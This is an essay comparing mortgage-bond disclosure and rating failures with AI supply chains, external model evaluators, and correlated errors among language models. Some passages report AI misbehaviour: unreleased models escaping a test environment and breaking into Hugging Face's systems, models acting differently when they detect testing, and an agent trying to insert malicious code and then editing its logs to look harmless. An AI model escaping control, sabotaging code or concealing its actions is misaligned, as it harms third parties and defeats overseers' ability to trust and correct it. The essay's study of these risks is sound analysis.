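The best evidence for disclosure comes from Europe. From January 2013, the European Central Bank required banks to report standardized data on each loan behind the asset-backed securities they used as collateral to borrow from it. Aytekin Ertan, Maria Loumioti and Regina Wittenberg-Moerman (2017), in *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency*, found that securitized loans made under the new regime defaulted less often and lost less when they did. The improvement was greater at banks facing stronger market discipline. Data can therefore help even if few investors read it closely, because lenders take more care when they expect scrutiny.

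Evidence from the same program also gives some support to the other side. Karthik Balakrishnan, Ertan and Yun Lee studied its effects and found that more transparency can make mortgage-backed bonds harder to trade, as the theory of opaque debt predicts.

In the United States, most of the evidence comes from car loans. Jed Neilson, Stephen Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities*, found that investors relied less on ratings after the SEC's rule took effect in November 2016. That is an improvement, since investors had relied heavily on AAA ratings before the crisis. The European and American studies show that data improves lending and pricing in ordinary years, but because none of them covers a national fall in house prices, they cannot show whether it would make investors take an unlikely disaster seriously.

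### Where the deals went

The American rule is untested on new home loans because no one has sold a private mortgage security under it. According to an SEC concept release (2025), 52 issuers sold registered private deals in 2004, only one has done so since 2009, and the last such sale was in June 2013. All private deals since then have been unregistered, nearly all of them under Rule 144A, which allows sales to large institutions without an SEC filing. Commissioner Mark Uyeda put these sales at more than $145 billion in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC seeks public input on reviving mortgage-backed securities market*. That is about an eighth of private issuance in 2006. Most of the market went to the government-linked firms, whose securities are exempt from registration and made up 92 percent of single-family issuance in 2024.

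The industry blames the rule, and Kenneth Bentsen, head of the securities industry's trade group SIFMA, told Congress in July 2025 that producing the data was impossible. That is an exaggeration, since only 105 of the 270 items apply to every loan and SEC rules already let issuers omit facts that are unknown and not reasonably available. The timing also weakens the industry's explanation, because registered sales stopped more than a year before the SEC adopted the rule and over three years before it took effect. Issuers could have registered deals without the new data during that time. Car lenders must also publish data on each loan, though fewer items, and they still register their bonds.

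The industry has a better case in commercial property. The trade group CREFC (2026) told the SEC that the registered share of private-label commercial mortgage bonds fell from 65 percent in 2014 to 29 percent in 2024, and its members say that regulatory costs discourage registration. The timing is consistent with that claim, but a cheaper unregistered market would draw issuers away even if providing the data cost nothing.

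Sellers of unregistered deals under Rule 144A commonly give buyers loan-level files, but these deals lack a common format and a public record that outsiders can study. That gap would have mattered a great deal before 2008, when most CDOs were private. The SEC's 2014 rule requires loan-level data even for securitizations of other securities, which would have made a drilldown possible, but it does not cover private deals. In 2010 the SEC had proposed requiring private sellers to provide the same data on request and issuers to publish each deal's payment rules as a computer program, but it adopted neither proposal. The second would have spared small investors much of the cost of Intex.

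### The 2025 release and the 2026 agenda

The SEC asked which data points to cut, change or add, and whether to let issuers omit any item if they explain why. It had rejected the omission option in 2014 because it would make deals harder to compare. Industry groups had earlier suggested removing items on foreclosures and losses and adding more detail on borrowers' incomes and credit scores and on the location and value of the house. Some of the added detail would help investors estimate the effect of falling house prices. Dropping the loss data would hurt later analysts, who would need it to learn how much money is recovered in a foreclosure.

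The SEC commissioners disagreed about why the deals were missing. Uyeda said the lack of deals "strongly suggests that the Commission's current approach does not work", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*, while Caroline Crenshaw doubted that disclosure burdens alone explained it. SIFMA's *Joint Trade Letter on Reg AB2 Concept Release* (2025) argued that a revived public market would bring in more investors and lower mortgage costs.

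Other requests would undo parts of the rating reforms. In November 2025 three trade groups asked the SEC to drop the disclosures meant to encourage unsolicited ratings (Ivey 2025, *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings*). CREFC, one of the three, also wants to shorten the five-day wait between publishing outside reviewers' findings and pricing a deal. Investors can act on a report like Clayton's only during that wait.

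By the summer of 2026 the SEC aimed to propose new rules in October, according to CREFC's *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A month later, Securities Law Blog's *The SEC's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) still listed the item at the earlier, pre-rule stage. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which now regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, kept an item on risk retention that appears to concern home loans. CREFC reads most of the new entries on the financial regulators' agendas as loosening or unwinding existing requirements.

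## What each party in an AI supply chain can see

Many AI products reach users through a chain of companies that divide the work much as lenders and banks did with home loans. The chain usually starts with a developer that trains a foundation model on a very broad range of data so that other companies can build on it. Some of those companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Others turn it into an agent, a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal and acts through software tools. The deployer is the company that puts the finished product to use.

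### One refund, six parties

Suppose a shoe retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers, change orders and pay refunds. Websites and data-labeling firms supply the training data. A large AI company trains the foundation model, and a software company fine-tunes it on old customer-service conversations. Other firms run the tools the agent uses to look up orders and send money.

| Party | What it can inspect | What it takes on trust |
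|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The text or labels it delivers | How the developer will use them |
| Foundation model developer | Its training process, its tests and the model itself | Where much of the data came from, and what customers will build |
| Software company | Its own examples and instructions, and the model's answers | The developer's data, tests and notice of changes |
| Tool provider | The requests that reach its service | That the agent had good reason to send them |
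| Retailer (deployer) | Conversations, refunds and complaints | Almost everything that happened before the agent arrived |
| Customer | One conversation | That the retailer will honor what the agent promises |

If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the software company can also study the model directly, though it usually can't see the training data.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no one in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while the business at the end of the chain knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. Suppliers may keep a known risk secret for commercial reasons, or may not realize they have created one. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. For example, an agent might combine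 a foundation model that tends to give in to insistent customers, fine-tuning examples from a shop with a generous returns policy, and a payment tool with no limit. Each part could pass an honest review, yet the agent would refund shoes that someone had worn for a year.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI. They would also hold suppliers responsible in proportion to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

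Companies also steer models with system prompts, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Several companies in a chain can add their own, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only the ones it wrote. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh used the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. The retailer may be able to see only one step, to the software company.

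Some deployers do not know that they are part of an AI supply chain. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, give the example of a tablet that staff use for medical records. A software update adds an AI-assisted keyboard, which starts to influence what staff enter, although nobody decided to adopt AI.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that users often see little of what happens upstream, but that large business customers can influence their suppliers. The early buyers of BBB mortgage tranches had the same kind of leverage over banks. A shoe retailer that uses AI probably lacks this leverage over its supplier.

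The retailer has one advantage over the buyer of a CDO, because it can test the product. It can send the agent requests from thousands of invented customers and count the bad refunds, whereas no investor in 2006 could try out a national fall in house prices. But the test covers only the situations the retailer thinks of, and its results may no longer hold if the developer updates the model the following week.

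### Explanations built on other companies' explanations

A deployer can also ask its suppliers to explain how their parts work. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to such explanations as they pass down the chain. Its example is a hiring tool that relies on other companies' software to read applications and score candidates. An employer that uses the tool may have to explain why it rejected someone.

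LIME, a common method for explaining a model's output, changes the applicant's details slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a straight line to the results. A company with access to every model could apply LIME to the whole system at once. In a supply chain, each company explains only its own model, and the next company multiplies that explanation by its own.

Suppose an extra year of experience really adds 0.5 points to a candidate's score, and each point really adds 2 to the hiring tool's rating. The supplier estimates the first effect at 0.6 and the employer estimates the second at 2.4, so both estimates are 20 percent too high.

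- true effect of a year's experience: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0
- effect the employer reports: 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44

If two companies' explanations are each 20 percent too high, the combined explanation is 44 percent too high. With four companies, it would be more than twice the true figure (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Real errors would not all point the same way, so some would cancel. But Hopkins and colleagues proved that even when the errors are random and average zero, the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

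They also simulated chains of small neural networks. As the chains became longer, or each company relied on more suppliers, the combined explanations drifted further from those made with full access. An applicant who followed a combined explanation would have had to change more to reverse the decision. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so the simulation supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the errors are in commercial products. The method is also better suited to tools that give a score than to agents that hold a conversation.

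The employer could avoid the problem by querying its suppliers' models itself. That takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues estimate that it could multiply the fees by a hundred or more. The cost discourages employers from checking, just as it discouraged CDO investors from doing drilldowns.

An AI supply chain is in one respect harder to trace than a mortgage CDO. Each home loan kept its own record however many times banks repackaged the bonds, so an analyst with enough computing power could still trace a CDO back to its loans. Hopkins and colleagues compare a trained model to a blended soup because training mixes the contributions together. Even a developer that has all the training data cannot easily tell which parts of that data produced a particular answer.

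Blending can also hide overlap. A company might fine-tune a model on a data set without knowing that the model's original training drew on the same material. Hopkins and colleagues warn that the model may then be overconfident about that material, and the company has no reason to check. The CDO teams made a similar mistake when they counted diversification twice.

### A map drawn from public documents

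In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues try to trace a whole chain from outside. They started with 36 developers of large models and ran automated Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs and recorded who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organizations.

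The map can trace connections across several companies in seconds. For instance, it records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They fully confirmed 45, found one error, and could not check the other four, in some cases because the web page had disappeared.

Omissions are a bigger problem than errors. Companies do not publish most of their contracts, and Cen and colleagues say that the map misses private deals. It is densest around the large developers and thinnest where products reach customers, so the shoe retailer and its software company would probably not appear. About 80 percent of the ties recorded in a given month come from a single document, often from a source with a stake in the story. Even heavily covered deals can be unclear. On the same day in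 February 2026, one outlet reported a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another reported that a deal for about $20 billion was close.

Even a complete map of an AI supply chain would show only who deals with whom, not how the parts would behave. UBS's count of the mortgage deals inside CDOs likewise identified the deals without showing how they would perform.

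### Who plays the rating agency

A few outside organizations test the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, though no one grades AI products the way the rating agencies graded mortgage bonds. The best known of these testers is METR, an American nonprofit.

Until recently, these organizations often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to the British evaluator Apollo Research. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that this is too late. In July 2026, long before there was a final version to test, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models for other companies to download. Apollo also warns that models may recognize a test, which makes the results less reliable.

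In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. The table compares the first two arrangements with credit ratings before 2008.

| | Credit ratings | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The bank selling the bonds | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the reviewer sees | Data the bank supplies | Much of what an employee sees | Material within an agreed scope |
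| Who can hold findings back | The bank, by hiring a different agency | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun working at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic withholds some information from the public because the information could help criminals or competitors, and it wants evaluators to judge that information on the public's behalf. METR had already done this on a smaller scale when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw five passages that the public version left out, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on private evidence.

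OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them employee-level access.

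Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how much a clean report is worth. Mortgage investors, by contrast, usually saw neither Clayton's results nor its sample sizes.

The weakest part of the new system is how evaluators are paid. METR says it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations. Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm that does take such payments. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is large enough not to depend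 on Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models.

AI evaluators so far face less commercial pressure than Moody's did. An AAA rating decided who could legally buy a bond, but no rule stops a retailer from using a model that nobody outside the developer has examined. A good review helps a developer's reputation, but the developer can ignore a bad one more easily than a bond issuer could ignore a low rating. If governments or insurers began to require evaluations, developers would have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

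Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is apt but also worrying, because the federal examiners who reviewed AIG's swaps in 2007 had good access and still accepted the company's own reasoning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions.

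These evaluators examine developers and their models, but nobody routinely examines the agents that other companies build on those models. A retailer that treated a good report on the foundation model as a report on its refund agent would repeat the CDO teams' mistake.

### Records that travel with a model

Records could carry some of this knowledge down the chain without an evaluator. Model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019, describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Sheh and Geappen compare them to the nutrition label on food. A bill of materials is closer to the list of ingredients. For an AI tool that summarizes meetings, the ingredients would include:

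- the foundation model and its training data
- anything used to fine-tune it
- the documents it looks up
- the system prompts
- the software around it

SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, now have fields for models and training data. A British project, TAIBOM, aims to cover the whole AI supply chain, but in late 2025 it still covered only a single neural network.

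Agents need another kind of record because their risk depends heavily on what they are allowed to do. A list of software parts might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether it can send an email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes listing an agent's tools, permissions, memory and approval steps. Dutta and Moharir applied this format to 13 open-source agents and found that seven were highly independent and had powerful tools.

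Dutta and Moharir also estimated that a software bill of materials would reveal 10.5 percent of the relevant types of risk, an AI bill of materials 20.9 percent, and their own format 100 percent. They chose the risks and designed their format to match, so its perfect score means little. The two low figures are more informative, since neither of the older formats was designed to record permissions.

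These figures depend on developers filling in the records properly, and many do not. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Developers usually completed the section on training but often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a deployer would need most. Large companies have also become less open. Major developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on a transparency index compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, although the researchers had changed some of the questions.

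Records about AI models tend to shrink as the models are adapted. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they adapted, much as MERS members entered their own loan transfers. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used these entries to build family trees from nearly two million models. They found that model cards became shorter from one generation to the next and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Information could be lost this way without anyone concealing it. Licenses also often became looser, sometimes in breach of the original terms.

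Software can create a signed record while a model is being trained, so that a company later in the supply chain can check that nobody has altered the record, but the signature cannot show that the record was complete.

### What European law makes suppliers pass on

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This must include the type and origin of the training data. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. For models already on sale when the duty began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

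Under the duty, developers may still protect their trade secrets, and most open-source models are exempt. The duty also reaches only one step down the chain, so the software company could demand information about the foundation model, but the retailer could not.

The Act gives deployers more rights when a system is "high-risk", a category that includes hiring tools. The seller must then supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy and known risks, and must agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information they will provide. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for hiring tools and similar systems until as late as December 2027. An agent that pays refunds for shoes is not normally high-risk, so the retailer would have to negotiate a contract that entitles it to this information.

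## Whether AI systems share hidden failures as mortgage bonds did

The shoe retailer could guard against bad refunds by buying a second AI product to check the first. The check would help little if both products make the same mistakes, which can happen if they run on the same foundation model or on models trained on much the same data. CDO buyers had a similar problem with pools of a hundred mortgage bonds that all depended on house prices.

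Some of this sharing is easy to see. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. Even if the three had equal shares, two deployments chosen at random would have the same supplier about one time in five. Whether models from different companies also fail together is harder to tell, because the suppliers' names would give no warning.

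### Five reviewers with a shared blind spot

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Five AI reviewers check the same work, and each misses 10 percent of the faults. The share of faults that gets past all five is:

- if their misses are independent: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 fault in 100,000
- if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share: about 0.05, or 1 fault in 20

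A company that tested one reviewer would measure the same 10 percent miss rate whether or not the reviewers shared a blind spot. To find a shared blind spot, someone has to compare which faults each reviewer misses, and suppliers have little reason to run that comparison across their rivals' products. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not catch the faults that the others miss because of it.

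### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

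Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern in 130 models. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even after the researchers accounted for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They also tested language models as judges of other models' answers. A Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had done better on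 a version of the test with known answers. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own received higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

More recent models show the effect too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors. They converted it into the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

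- effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses. The open-weight models are smaller, and anyone can download them.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of a majority vote |
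|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

At an error correlation of 0.56, a judge that errs 8 percent of the time shares about 60 percent of its errors with any other judge. That is close to the invented example, in which half of each reviewer's misses were shared. Leading models from different companies had almost the same error correlation as three Google models.

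### When every model fails

An average correlation can understate the chance that a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A Gaussian copula, the kind of formula used to rate CDOs, predicted 2.3 percent when Chen fitted it to the correlation between each pair of models.

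The formula matched the data for pairs of models but increasingly underestimated shared failures as the group grew. In a Gaussian copula, unless the correlation is perfect, the chance that every model fails shrinks toward zero as more models join. A blind spot common to every model keeps that chance from falling below a fixed level, like the 5 percent in the example with five reviewers. Chen compares this to the pricing of CDOs, where traders had to assume higher correlations for extreme losses than for ordinary ones. With only 17 shared failures in the data, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

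Chen tested AI models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. When he removed the options from 79 of these questions, he found 10 that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide shared failures, because in a large group some model will probably guess correctly. However, a panel of five AI judges marked the open answers, and those judges may also share errors.

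When every model gets a question wrong, the error does less harm if their answers differ, because users can notice the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, which gives users little warning. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

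### Hard questions or shared training

Models might agree on wrong answers because the questions would mislead people too, or because the official answers are wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested the second explanation with 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. An audit marked 5.5 percent of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions barely changed the models' average errors.

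AI models appear to share mistakes more than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

The causes of shared failures remain uncertain. Companies train on overlapping public text, adapt models from common bases and use the same tests, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out. Some also train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass on traits that nobody would notice in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that did not fit a strict format, then trained a copy of the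 original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favorite animal in 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before the training. Harmful tendencies passed between models the same way.

The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins, so it cannot explain why unrelated models make the same mistakes. But it shows that inspecting training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. The closest parallel in the mortgage chain is a loan file that recorded a borrower's income but not the broker's doubts about it.

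### What simulations suggest about markets

Test scores do not show what happens when many models act at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each decision that the gap between a share's price and its true value could explain, then compared the remainders. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remainders were, whether or not the same company had made both. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

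If N traders act alike to some degree, the variance of their average unexplained decision is:

- (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ², where σ² is the variance for one trader and ρ is the correlation

Adding traders reduces the part of the variance specific to each trader but not the part they share, just as pooling mortgages removed local risks but not the risk of a national fall in prices. Ross and colleagues put the variance at 0.021 for one model and 0.010 for an unlimited number, so adding models can remove only about half of it.

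They then simulated a market in one stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random, and the price became more accurate as AI traders made up more of the market. In another version, every AI trader received comments claiming that the reported value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI did all the trading in this version, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

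This simulation shows what a shared false belief could do, but not how likely one is. Each simulated market used copies of one model, and the comments told the traders to act on the lower value, so Ross and colleagues largely built in the shared mistake. The simulation did not test whether more capable models cause worse crashes.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably a poor match for the job, so shared errors account for only part of the gap.

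### Brunnermeier on what a group can understand

Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, asks when people can safely rely on things they do not understand themselves. In his definition, someone understands a thing well enough for a given question if learning more correct detail would not change the answer. A group can understand what no member does if institutions that the members have good reason to trust join their partial knowledge. This requires that:

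- at least one member understands each part
- the institutions can judge performance, notice when something goes wrong and impose consequences

Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899, though nobody explained how it works until 1971. Doctors could rely on it because its effects were stable and the institutions that tested it were trustworthy. The explanation did not change how they prescribed it.

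By this definition, the mortgage chain mostly failed to join its parts. Even the rating agencies did not combine what their own mortgage and CDO teams knew. AI could also remove one of the parts, because a neural network learns its rules from data and engineers often cannot explain a particular decision in human terms. If thousands of firms delegated decisions to the same model, they would all be missing the same part.

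Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for and expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks. His aspirin example also suggests that people could trust a model they cannot explain if its behavior stayed stable and enough tests had covered it. The argument therefore depends on whether models behave the same way in tests and in use. Brunnermeier cites controlled experiments in which models acted differently when they detected signs of testing, but he notes that these experiments do not show how common such behavior is.

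### Where the comparison with mortgages breaks down

Testing is far easier for AI than it was for mortgage bonds. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270, far less than a thorough analysis of a single CDO. Researchers can measure the correlation between models before anything goes wrong, while the rating agencies had to guess the correlation between bonds using data from years without a national fall in house prices. But such tests need questions with known answers, and they have the same limits as the retailer's tests of its agent.

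AI harms also lack a common unit. Banks estimate a loan's expected loss by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt lost and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapts this formula to AI agents, using the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far it reaches. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful action at each step has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one in 100 steps. The formula stops working when the harms are too different to add up, as they would be if an agent leaked medical records, paid the wrong person and broke a law.

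Banks hold capital to cover losses, but no amount of capital can make leaked records private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only way to deal with irreversible harm is to prevent it, for example by denying an agent the power to cause it. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that reviewers cannot catch an irreversible action in time. A retailer could sometimes give reviewers that time, for instance by holding large refunds for a day.

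A model, unlike a loan, might also adapt to the checks on it. In the mortgage chain only people adapted, as when Fremont offered rejected loans again. Brunnermeier reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described tests in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If many copies of one model learned to recognize a test, they could all pass it and then misbehave in the same way.

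A skeptic of this comparison could argue that sharing a good model usually helps. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a vote among three highly correlated leading models beat a vote among a more varied group of eleven, and Chen found that mixing strong and weak models usually lowered accuracy. A developer can also correct a flawed model for every customer at once, while nobody could repair 4,500 bad loans after the sale. Losses on mortgage bonds spread partly because their holders had borrowed against them, whereas a bad refund does not make a retailer's lenders demand their money back.

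These are good reasons to think that most shared AI errors will do little harm. They are less reassuring for banks and funds that use the same models to approve loans or trade with borrowed money. A quick correction also requires someone to notice the error, which is difficult when the product that should catch it makes the same mistake.

### Stress tests and limits on shared models

Brunnermeier proposes that central banks add a scenario to their stress tests in which a widely used AI model fails, criminals compromise it or its developer suddenly withdraws it. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an older version and keep essential services running. This would prepare them for an outage but would help less with a hidden error, because a bank might not know that it needed to switch, and the rival model might make the same error.

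Ross and colleagues suggest auditing groups of models together, as supervisors add up exposures across banks. The studies of shared errors show that this is practical for published models. An auditor would also need to know which firms use which models. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that a fund cannot see whether its competitors use similar ones. Financial regulators could demand that information, but other industries may have no regulator with that power.

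Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong. Brunnermeier suggests requiring variety in the design of trading systems, making it easy to switch models, and preserving a separate market where people can trade if AI trading breaks down. The evidence on shared errors makes a simple limit hard to design. If leading models from different companies make nearly the same mistakes, using three suppliers may give little more protection than using one.

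A limit based on measured errors would be better targeted, but it could force some firms to use weaker models. Each firm has a reason to choose the most accurate model, even if the system would be safer with more variety. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents relying on one another's output can move together even if they run on different models.

### Insurance against a failure that hits everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The insurer expects claims of $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, $20 million would cover the claims in all but one or two years in a thousand. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about one year in a hundred. AIG faced this kind of risk when it insured CDOs that could all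 lose value together.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a company's AI model supplier, because they consider that risk uninsurable for now. The exclusion would protect insurers but leave companies without cover for the failure they would be most likely to share. Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, so insurers may be carrying this risk without pricing it. Past claims are a poor guide to prices because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

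For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest several sources of money:

- a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens
- a government guarantee

Cristian Trout and his coauthors think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data on incidents and modeled catastrophes together. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

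Buyers of catastrophe bonds covering AI failures would face some of the problems that mortgage investors had. They would need to estimate how likely a shared failure is, with almost no past failures to study. A government guarantee would avoid that problem by passing the risk to taxpayers, but it could weaken companies' incentive not to rely on the same model as everyone else.
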